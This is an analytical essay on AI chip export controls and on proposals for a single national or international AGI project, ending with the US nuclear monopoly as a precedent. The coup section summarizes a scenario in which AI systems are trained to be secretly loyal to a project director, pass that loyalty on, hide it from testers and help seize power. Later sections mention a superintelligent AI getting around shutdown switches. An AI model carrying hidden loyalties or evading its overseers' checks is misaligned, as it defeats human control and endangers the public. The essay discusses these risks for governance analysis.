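In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped companies from selling China the best AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. The chip limit depended partly on how fast chips exchange data with one another, so Nvidia slowed those connections in the chips it sold to China. To close this loophole, the administration based the limit on processing power instead a year later, and Nvidia designed the weaker H20 to comply. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own equipment controls in 2023.

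The diffusion rule of January 2025 extended chip licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, such as Japan, Germany and the UK | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most of the world, including Brazil, India, Poland and Switzerland | About 50,000 H100-class chips per country through 2027, with more for approved companies and for governments that signed agreements |
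| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes | Effectively none |

American cloud companies could build more in second-tier countries, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one of them. The rule also required licenses to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, unless the weights were open.

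The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. One of its complaints was that the rule had insulted dozens of friendly countries by calling them second-tier. Individual deals followed, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department let state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

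### Reversals on China, and the bills in Congress

Policy on China also changed several times. The administration banned sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again a few months later, and in December agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. Sacks defended allowing sales on the theory, explained in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), that if Chinese companies can't buy American chips, they will buy Huawei's, and the United States will lose both revenue and leverage.

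A January 2026 rule moved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It capped shipments of each chip at half of that chip's American sales and required exporters to certify that Chinese buyers would screen their own customers, to keep the chips from the military. Critics doubted that anyone could check this once the chips were in China. The Chinese government told companies to pause their orders, then approved some orders on condition that the buyers also purchase Chinese chips. Faisal reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December 2026.

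The AI OVERWATCH Act would take some of these decisions away from the president. In the version that a House committee passed 42 to 2 in January, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress 30 days before it licensed chips such as the H200 for China, Russia and several other countries. Congress could then block the sale by resolution. The department would have to refuse licenses for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line. The ban would also cover chips roughly as powerful as the H200 that were first sold after January 1, 2026, so Nvidia couldn't design a new chip to fall just under the limit, as it did with the H20.

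Congress's power to block sales is weak in practice. Khawam notes that members have introduced about 300 similar resolutions against arms sales since the 1970s and have never stopped a sale, because the president can veto the resolution. The requirement would at least make the sales public before they happened. According to Faisal, the version that congressional leaders have agreed to add to the defense bill would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries.

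The defense bill is also due to include the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The version senators introduced in April would give allies 150 days, or 240 with a waiver, to stop selling China chipmaking tools that it can't yet make well enough or in sufficient numbers. If an ally refused, the Commerce Department would impose the ban on that ally's companies, and any amount of American content in a machine would justify this.

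Restrictions on servicing chipmaking tools matter as much as restrictions on selling them. China has imported hundreds of Dutch lithography machines that need constant maintenance, according to the Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which supports the bill. A ban on servicing would therefore affect factories that China has already equipped. Negotiators have since replaced the proposed ban with a requirement that ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, get American permission to service restricted tools.

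ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the US chip curbs bill goes "way too far" and that the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its own export control list. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, says the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defense, core government work or vital infrastructure. Exports of other technologies would need a license.

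China's draft export controls cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through an online interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They exempt technology already public through open-source releases. China could therefore keep publishing weights and offering online services to foreigners, while its government gained a say over which models Chinese companies install in other countries. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that some transfers have required advance registration since the day the draft came out.

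### How the world's AI compute is divided

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI clusters and China about 15%, which leaves roughly 10% for all other countries combined. The paper uses public reports of about 500 clusters and estimates each one's performance from the number and type of its chips.

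The figures are for March 2025 and come from a sample that Pilz and colleagues think held only 10% to 20% of the world total. The sample could easily miss clusters with secretive owners, many of whom are probably Chinese. Pilz and colleagues also assign each cluster to the country where it is located, so an American company's data center in Malaysia counts as Malaysian, even if a Chinese company rents it.

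Production figures also point to a large American lead. Khawam reports that the January cap would have let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Since the cap was half of American sales, American customers must have bought about 1.8 million such chips, equal to about four years of Chinese production at the expected 2026 rate, not counting Blackwell chips.

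### The case for a coalition of democracies

Amodei made the fullest recent case for controls in the June 2026 essay that also proposed licensing:

1. AI may soon amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and would then be the main source of military and economic power. Of 100 million such geniuses, 10 million could work on strategy, 10 million on drones, and so on. A country three years behind might be as helpless as medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.
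2. AI could make repression by autocracies deeper and possibly permanent.
3. It is therefore very important that the most powerful countries be democracies, or at least have strong protections against such repression.
4. Democracies control the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, and American controls have contributed a great deal to the American lead.
5. Democracies should therefore share chips and equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. They should also defend one another and share the economic benefits, so that other countries want to join.

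Members would stay sovereign but would have to reject AI-powered repression. Ideally, every country would eventually join. Amodei calls MATCH and OVERWATCH a good first step.

The second premise is the strongest, and Caplan's argument about totalitarian governments also supports it. The conclusion is weaker, because today's controls don't divide the world into democracies and autocracies. The diffusion rule put India and Brazil in the second tier, and the later deals favored two Gulf monarchies. MATCH would let the United States overrule the Netherlands, which is hard to reconcile with a coalition of sovereign equals. Both sides of the American debate have money at stake, since Amodei runs a company that competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would profit from supplying them.

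Critics also worry that the hierarchy could become permanent. Poor countries have often caught up by importing machines and learning to use them. If AI speeds up the design of better AI and chips, the countries that start with the most compute may pull further ahead every year, and a country that joins the coalition late may never become more than a customer. Amodei's promise of open membership would address this concern only if the founders kept it after they no longer needed new members.

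### Have the controls slowed China?

Chinese developers are short of chips. In January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years at no more than 20%, and blamed the shortage of compute. The same shortage led Moonshot to stop taking new subscribers in July. If China had bought everything the January cap allowed, its supply of new chips for the year would have roughly tripled, from about 450,000 to 1.35 million. Export policy can therefore make a large difference to China's supply, although Beijing itself chose to forgo some of the missing imports.

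Despite export controls, the best open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot was only about three months behind Anthropic's best public model on one index in December 2026. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 of the slowed-down chips that Nvidia had designed for China. Smuggling also adds to China's supply. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said jointly that prosecutors had charged 17 people over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. At roughly $30,000 a chip, each billion dollars buys about 33,000 chips, or 7% of China's expected production for 2026. On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he believes smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

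A rough calculation suggests that the two sets of facts are compatible. Suppose that each year, leading developers use four times as much training compute and better algorithms make each unit of compute 2.8 times as effective. Effective compute then grows about 11-fold a year, and a country with 1/k of the leader's compute, but the same algorithms and growth rate, trails by log k / log 11 years.

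| Compute compared with the leader | Time behind |
|---|---|
| One-half | 3.5 months |
| One-fifth | 8 months |
| One-tenth | 11.5 months |

If export controls kept China at a fifth of American compute when it would otherwise have had half, they widened the gap in AI capability by four to five months. The measured gap is even smaller than this calculation predicts, perhaps because Chinese developers learn from American models and concentrate their chips on a few projects, or because American companies hold back their best models. The United States would need more than a thousand times as much compute as China to gain a three-year lead this way.

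Amodei could fairly reply that a lead of a few months will matter much more if AI begins to improve itself quickly. Chips also determine how many copies of a model a country can run. If the United States could run 100 million copies of a genius-level model, China, with a fifth of the chips, could run 20 million equally capable copies. The export controls have probably limited how much AI China can use more than how good its models are.

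It is harder to say whether export controls have also pushed China to build its own chip industry. Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero, which gave Huawei customers it could hardly have won otherwise. But China was subsidizing chipmakers long before 2022, and in January 2026 Wei Shaojun of China's semiconductor association said the country would pursue its own technology even if it imported Nvidia's. Sacks is probably right that controls speed up this effort, but selling chips wouldn't stop it. Equipment controls are easier to defend on this point than chip controls, because they slow China's chip industry directly.

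### Less risk, or more American power?

Export controls might reduce catastrophic risk by giving the leading companies more time. A developer with an eight-month lead can spend three months on safety and stay ahead, while one with a three-month lead can't. But the export rules don't require companies to use the time that way, and they don't address accidents in American laboratories.

Controls may also make the race more hostile. In the simplest model by Armstrong and colleagues, where enmity matters as much as the number of teams, removing one of three teams would not reduce the risk if it raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75. Controls could also make it harder to get China's agreement to test models for biological weapons, which Amodei himself considers essential. And a government that expects to become defenseless has a reason to act before that happens, the danger Bostrom calls a "safe first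 strike". Controls could raise or lower catastrophic risk overall, depending heavily on whether the leaders use their lead to slow down.

Export controls have a much clearer effect on power than on safety. They give the United States more of the world's compute than it would otherwise have, and let its officials influence who gets the rest. People who trust the United States more than China may consider this an acceptable downside, or even the main benefit. But a policy can increase American power without improving safety, and vice versa.

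### A middle-income democracy without top chips

No current rule denies Brazil all advanced chips, and even the diffusion rule would have allowed it about 50,000. At the chip speed assumed earlier, those could have done 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. Alternatively, at about 32 H200s per copy, they could have run about 1,500 copies of a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, each serving many people at once. Brazil could do neither if the United States refused to let it have any advanced chips.

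Banning chip exports to Brazil would make the world hardly any safer. Brazil has no company near the frontier of AI, and a Brazilian terrorist could still use a foreign AI service or rent chips elsewhere to run a downloaded model. Resale of Brazil's chips to China is a real concern, but location checks and inspections would prevent much of it without a ban.

Brazil would lose a lot of independence. Its hospitals, banks and army would have to rent AI from abroad, and the order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how quickly such access can end. The United States has put economic pressure on Brazil before. In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs of up to 50% on Brazilian goods, partly because Brazil was prosecuting its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. China could offer an alternative, but it has few chips to spare, and its draft controls could give Beijing a veto over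 some of the models its companies install in Brazil.

OVERWATCH contains a partial remedy. Its January version would let approved American cloud companies put advanced chips in countries like Brazil without some of the usual licenses, as long as they kept ownership and control. Brazilians would get the computing power, but the US government could still make the owner switch it off. If the United States instead sold Brazil the chips on condition that it secure them, report their location and not resell them, those conditions would prevent most of the same smuggling, and Brazil would control its own computers.

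## A single national or international AGI project

Export controls hold back rival countries but leave several American companies racing one another. A single AGI project would end that race by letting only one organization train the most capable models. Supporters hope the project would have time to be careful and only one set of weights to guard. Critics point out that nobody else would have comparable AI to stop it with.

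### Three designs

The best-known design is a national project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would work together under government direction, roughly as defense contractors work for the Pentagon, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He argued that no startup could safely handle superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and that the United States had to reach it before China.

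In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It was the first of 32 recommendations, according to the government technology publication MeriTalk. The commission wanted to fund AI, cloud and data-center companies through multiyear contracts, which could easily have left several developers competing instead of creating a single project. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a journalist's response published the same day, calls the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare".

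In the second design, an international consortium, several governments would own the project together and ban frontier training outside it.

The third design limits what the monopoly does. One organization would handle pre-training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson suggest this in their paper for Forethought as a way to minimize a single project's power, and either a national or an international project could adopt it. But companies adapt a model by training it further, which can add dangerous abilities. The project would have to limit how much compute the companies used for this, or the race would resume at the adaptation stage.

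### Official steps in 2026

No government has announced a project of any of these kinds. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) observed that no national government or international body was publicly known to run a frontier AGI effort. Official steps since then fall well short of one.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI, is the US program that sounds most like a single national AGI project. Officials compare its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. But it spreads its money widely, according to figures in Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). In July 2026 the Energy Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy and new materials. Universities lead 168 of the projects and companies only 19. Federal commitments exceed $5 billion, but the program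 gives nobody a monopoly on training frontier models.

In June 2026, Trump said the US government might take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic did not take part. Government stakes wouldn't merge the companies, but if one owner controlled them all, they would have much less reason to expose one another's problems.

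The idea has supporters and opponents on both sides of politics. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues from the left that oligarchs can't be trusted with a weapon of mass destruction. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocks Republicans who spent years denouncing socialism and now welcome federal stakes in private firms. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes both government ownership and central management.

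Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a paper by the research organization RAND that advises Washington not to commit itself yet, but to spend money now on keeping its options open, for example on tools to verify international agreements and plans for a crisis. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

### One western project or several?

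Hadshar and Davidson compare how one Western AGI project and several would affect racing within the West, racing with China, the security of model weights, and the concentration of power.

A single project would have no Western competitor to beat, so it would be under less pressure to neglect safety. This benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project might still race one another, and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. Competition also has benefits that a merger would lose. Rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. They also make safer products, at least where customers can tell the difference.

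A single project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. A large lead would let the United States pause at a dangerous moment without falling behind, and pooling compute might extend it. On the growth rates assumed in the discussion of export controls, three equal companies that merged their compute would gain about five and a half months. But if the merged project was more bureaucratic and made progress only two-thirds as fast, it would lose that gain in about 16 months. China might also respond by merging its own developers, which could cancel the gain at once, or by trying to slow the United States down, for instance with a blockade of Taiwan. And if politicians had created the project to beat China, its leaders would find it hard to explain why they were stopping.

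The strongest argument for a merger seems to be security, because thieves would have fewer targets and the project would have more money and government help. If thieves have an independent 10% chance of stealing the weights from each of three equally advanced projects, the chance of at least one theft is 27%. A merger would reduce this to 10%, unless the richer target attracted much more serious attacks. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to be more useful against ordinary thieves than against China, which has great resources and would have an even stronger motive.

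Hadshar and Davidson have little doubt that a single project would concentrate power, because it would have no rivals to expose abuse, less reason to give the public access, and closer ties to the government. The loss of access could matter a great deal, since they have in mind AI that could transform what ordinary people can do. Closer ties would let the project use the state's other resources, and officials who depended on the project would judge its conduct less independently.

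Good design could reduce all three effects. A law could require the project to sell access through many companies, publish its risk assessments and stay out of lobbying and the media. But these protections would last only as long as the policy did, because a monopoly, unlike a company with competitors, can stop serving its customers without failing.

### How firm is the verdict?

Hadshar and Davidson conclude, with great uncertainty, that centralizing is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They are more confident that nobody should be sure it would be good. They also think the choice between one project and several matters less than how well the chosen arrangement is run.

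The most important objection is that the verdict depends on how likely AI is to take over. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people who work on the problem would put it. Suppose a single project would cut the risk of AI takeover by a fifth but add 4 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The project would then be worthwhile only if the risk of takeover without it were above 20%. At 10%, it would prevent 2 points of risk and add 4, while at 50% it would prevent 10 points and add the same 4.

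Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that a merger would reduce the risk of takeover much, because they expect China to speed up in response. Even a high estimate of that risk therefore doesn't settle whether to merge. If the merger led to a fiercer race and raised the risk by a tenth instead of cutting it by a fifth, someone whose original estimate was 50% would have more reason to oppose it than someone whose estimate was 10%. China's reaction is at least as important as the original estimate, and no easier to predict.

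Another objection is that several projects may be impossible to secure well enough, since a thief needs to break into only the weakest. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect them all, but say they are not security experts. In practice, every additional project needs its own vetted staff and protected data centers, and skilled security staff are scarce. If even one theft could lead to a catastrophe, this is a serious argument for one project, or at most two or three.

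Critics can also doubt that regulation would restrain several competing companies, and American policy in late 2026, with its voluntary accord and auditors chosen by the companies, supports them. But the government that has failed to regulate several companies would also have to design and oversee the single project. Hadshar and Davidson point out that both arrangements would probably be good under a competent government and bad under an incompetent one.

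Supporters of a merger also commonly argue that a single project is coming anyway, so it would be better to plan a good one now. Hadshar and Davidson agree that planning would be wise if a merger were inevitable. They don't think it is, because more than one firm could survive rising costs and governments can work closely with several contractors.

### How one project could lead to a coup

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. Like Amodei, they fear that AI could replace the people who might refuse a dictator's orders. A single project would make two dangers especially severe: secret loyalties, which make an AI system serve someone other than its official users, and exclusive access to the best AI.

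The paper illustrates this with an invented "Project Prometheus", which the US government launches in 2030. The plot goes roughly like this:

1. The director gradually replaces the project's researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, so fewer people are left who could refuse an order or report it.
2. He tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on to its successor.
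3. The military installs the project's AI in its drones, tanks and communications. It tests the systems first and finds nothing, because the project knows far more than anyone else about hiding loyalties and detecting them.
4. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

Rival projects could interfere at the third step. Suppose three auditors had AI as good as the project's, and each independently missed a hidden loyalty half the time. All three would miss it only one time in eight. A single project has no equals to hire as auditors, and if it uses its own AI as the checker, the checker may share the loyalty. Rival projects' systems could also monitor one another once the military was using them. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several independent developers as one safeguard,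 which would be impossible under a single project.

Exclusive access to the most capable AI is dangerous even without robot soldiers. A few people with far better AI than everyone else could use it to hack military systems, design weapons in secret or plan a political campaign that exploits weaknesses in the constitution. A president could do this as easily as a project director, since a president already has lawful authority over the army and could demand unmonitored use of the best models on national security grounds.

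The scenario depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts and on armed forces that trust it, so it describes a possible future danger. By 2025, researchers had shown that they could train a model to hide its intentions, but the deception was crude, and building it into a major product would have taken a lot of work that colleagues would probably have noticed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the risk would also be serious with several projects, since a company's chief executive could try the same thing. A single project would make the attempt easier to hide and much harder to resist.

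They therefore advise against centralizing unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government centralizes anyway, they recommend that several organizations sell access to the models, and that legislators, courts and preferably allied countries oversee the project. They also say the AI should refuse to break the law or to plant secret loyalties. Different teams within the project should control different stages of training, and outsiders should keep a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that later tampering can be detected.

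A determined leader could remove many of these protections. The paper responds that many people who would seize power given an easy chance wouldn't spend years creating one. That is probably true of most officials, but a job with this much power might attract the ones who would.

### Should the project be secret?

A national AGI project would probably be at least partly secret. Bostrom notes that Harry Truman didn't know about the Manhattan Project until he became president after Franklin Roosevelt's death.

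Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues the opposite in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He argues that secrecy raises the risk of losing control of AGI, because a secret project has to rely on its own small group of safety researchers, who are under deadline pressure and may come to share their leaders' assumptions. Outside scientists can't point out mistakes in work they don't know about. He also argues that secrecy concentrates power, because if only a few executives and officials know that AGI exists, nobody else can object to what they do with it until it may be too late.

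A project can be open about some things without giving spies and rivals much help. Legislators and outside researchers would learn a great deal from the results of safety tests, the rules the project trains its AI to follow and the names of the people who can give it orders. News of a breakthrough is riskier to release because it might prompt China to speed up, but the project could still tell members of Congress from both parties and outside auditors, as Forethought suggests for information that is too dangerous to publish.

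### An international project modeled on Intelsat

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most concrete plan for a consortium. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its founding membership would make it harder for China to join.

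Members would need the project's approval to train models above 10^27 FLOP. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Non-member countries that agreed not to compete would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade with members.

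The plan mainly aims to give one developer a monopoly, at least for a while, so that it can slow down when AI starts improving itself, and to stop any one country from controlling superintelligence. *AGI and World Government*, also from Forethought, explains why the second aim matters. Whoever governs the first AGI project decides what its AI will obey. If that AI quickly becomes superintelligent, the project's board may in effect govern the world. A board drawn from several democracies is less likely to turn into a dictatorship than a single government, because each member fears domination by the others.

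The same paper defends excluding most of humanity from the coalition. It argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold, while extending it to all eight billion adds only a further 80-fold increase. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. These are reasons to prefer a coalition to a dictator, but they would hardly satisfy an Indian or a Nigerian who had no vote. Forethought's better argument is that the United States would never agree to a more equal plan.

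Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes modeling an international AGI project on Intelsat, the organization that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The paper shows that Intelsat worked, covering every inhabited region within five years while the rival Soviet system stayed small. The United States had the technology to build the network alone but chose to work with partners, mainly to win other countries' support during the Cold War.

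The consortium plan faces serious objections. Involving more governments would add bureaucracy and give more people the chance to leak the weights, and well-regulated private companies might concentrate power less. Forethought's newsletter edition *An international project to develop AGI* adds that its author has become more hesitant, partly because AI self-improvement may be less explosive than it once seemed and ordinary commercial incentives may solve alignment.

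### When could the United States act alone?

In Forethought's plan, votes depend on ownership. The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would receive another 10%. Later investors, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries' shares would carry votes.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. A two-thirds majority would be required for major decisions, including which company builds the AI, what rules it must follow, and when to deploy a model or release its weights. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need partners for these decisions. The other eight founders together would be just enough, adding their 15% of the votes to its 52%.

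But the shares that companies buy could change this. If the project counts only shares that carry votes, the American proportion rises as companies buy in:

| Who owns the last 23% | Shares with votes | American share of votes | Can the US pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries own it all | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| Companies own half | 88.5 | 58.8% | No |
| Companies own it all | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |

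The United States reaches two-thirds of the votes once companies own 22 of the 23 percentage points. The plan leaves unclear whether the 10% reserved for countries in good standing carries votes. If it also carried none, companies would need to own only 12 points.

The main proposal's second safeguard requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to any major decision. That is six of the nine, so the United States would need the votes of five other founders. The draft treaty at the end of the paper leaves this rule out. The omission may be an oversight, but under the draft as written, one country could decide alone what a superintelligent AI should obey.

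Intelsat's voting rule was sturdier because the United States couldn't pass important decisions alone, however large its share of the votes became. It began with about 60%, and important decisions needed its votes plus another 12.5% from other members. For some decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, which was exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. An AGI treaty could copy this by requiring a fixed number of votes from members other than the largest.

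Voting rules also need protection against a member that ignores them. Half of the data centers would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut the data centers down. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide the key so that any six founders, but no fewer, could unlock them. This protects a stored copy well but does much less for a model in use, because the chips have to work with the unlocked weights, and half of the chips would be in the United States.

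The switches would then be the main defense against a seizure, and Forethought suspects that the United States would refuse them. It suggests a milder alternative, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. That might be easier to accept, but the United States would still have half of the chips working after the other founders destroyed theirs.

### Open global investment

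Bostrom proposes spreading ownership without creating a government project. Under Open Global Investment, one or more ordinary companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy their shares. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and could block dangerous products, but would promise not to nationalize them. In a preamble, Bostrom calls this close to the status quo and says he offers it without great conviction, for comparison with other plans.

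Shared ownership of an AGI company could rely on company law and property rights, which already exist and are familiar, whereas a treaty organization could take years to set up. Shares might also give rivals a reason to cooperate. A Chinese fund that owned part of the leading American company would profit from its success, so Beijing might race a little less desperately. Rich and influential Americans who owned shares would resist any attempt to confiscate them.

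Bostrom also argues that the open investment model is fairer than a national project. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything, worldwide share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92. A US project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. Open investment would include more countries, but it would distribute influence by wealth, and in the United States the richest 1% already own 54% of publicly traded shares. Americans without savings would have more say in a democratic national project.

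Ownership and control can also be separated. In Bostrom's example, Class A shares carry one vote each, and Class C shares, which go to founders and other key parties, carry 1,000. If a company issued a billion Class A shares and a million Class C shares, the Class C holders would own about 0.1% of the company and cast half the votes. Bostrom would like both classes to be widely held, but founders have obvious reasons to keep the Class C shares.

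Bostrom doesn't decide between one company and several. If there were only one, the government might help it buy its competitors and restrict their access to chips. Most of Hadshar and Davidson's worries about a single project would then apply, however many people owned shares. Bostrom also concedes that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI advanced very quickly, so officials might have to work inside the company. That would give the government better information but weaken the independence from the state that makes the model attractive.

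### What would still bind the project?

Any of these projects might gain a decisive lead, with AI so far ahead of others' that the project could dominate everyone else. Laws and votes work because somebody can enforce them, so each design needs a check that would still work if the project had such a lead.

| Design | Main checks before a decisive lead | What might still bind it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
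| US national project | Congress, courts, elections, employees who can refuse orders | Very little, apart from rules trained into the AI |
| International consortium | Votes, divided keys, shutdown switches | Data centers and switches abroad, until the project builds replacements |
| Pre-training only | Companies with similar models | The same companies, if they stay close enough |
| Open investment, one company | Shareholders, courts, regulators | The host government, if it acts in time, and assets abroad |
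| Open investment, several companies | Rivals and regulators | Rivals, if none falls far behind |

The national project is the worst option because nearly all of its checks depend on one government, which might itself need checking. The consortium's switches are a better check because a foreign leader could use them without an American court's permission. But they would be useful only for a limited time, because a superintelligent AI might find a way around them or help build data centers that lack them.

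A safer approach is to stop the lead from becoming decisive. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. At the growth rate assumed earlier, buyers would be about eleven and a half months behind. If AI sped up progress fivefold, that lag would shrink to about ten weeks, so the rule would keep buyers closer to the leader when months mattered most. Nobody knows whether a tenfold compute gap is small enough to prevent domination, and selling weights to more developers also gives thieves more places to steal them.

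Rules trained into the AI could constrain even a project with no rivals left. If its systems reliably refused to help anyone seize power, the project's director could not use them to do so, however many there were. Outsiders would have to verify this before the project pulled far ahead, while their own AI was still good enough to detect a secret loyalty. They would also have to agree on who may change the rules later, since that person could remove the restriction.

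The last safeguard in the consortium plan is an expiry date. Forethought would have members renegotiate the arrangement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. There is some encouraging precedent in Intelsat, the satellite network, where the United States kept a similar promise and accepted a 40% cap on its votes in 1973. But Forethought also notes that Intelsat needed ground stations in other countries, so the United States could never have run it without its partners' consent. A project with superintelligent AI might be able to operate without anyone else's consent.

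## The state monopoly over nuclear technology as a precedent

The closest precedent for a national AGI project is the monopoly over nuclear technology that the United States created after the Second World War. Congress set it up through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which President Harry Truman signed almost exactly a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Act put a five-member civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of the whole field:

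- **Material.** The Commission owned all the fissile material in the country (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb) and every plant that could make enough of it for a weapon.
- **Weapons.** The Commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year. The president decided when to hand them to the armed forces.
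- **Private use.** Companies needed a license. Before it could license a new kind of use, the Commission had to report to Congress and wait 90 days. It also had to refuse or restrict licenses that might help a private monopoly to grow.
- **Information.** All data on making or using nuclear weapons, producing fissile material or generating power from it became "restricted data", unless the Commission decided that publication was safe. Anyone who disclosed such data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

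Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official classifies a document. Lawyers therefore call restricted data "born secret". An early version of the bill favored openness. According to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress replaced that version's section on the "dissemination" of information with one on its "control".

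### One agency to promote and to regulate

Congress let companies build and run reactors in 1954, mainly because officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would win what one commissioner called a "nuclear power race". The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* kept the fuel under government ownership. It also made the Commission responsible for making weapons, promoting civilian nuclear power and protecting the public from it. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, calls these roles "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

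The conflict soon became obvious. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Commission's expert safety committee said it had too little information to be sure that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was under review, the Commission's chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The Commission voted three to one to approve construction, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. It refused to give the committee's report to the governor of Michigan. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

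In Walker's account, the Commission's officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that anyone would build the reactors, though he doesn't accuse them of ignoring safety. An AI agency ordered to protect both the public and a national lead in AI would be similarly tempted to assume that safety problems would be solved.

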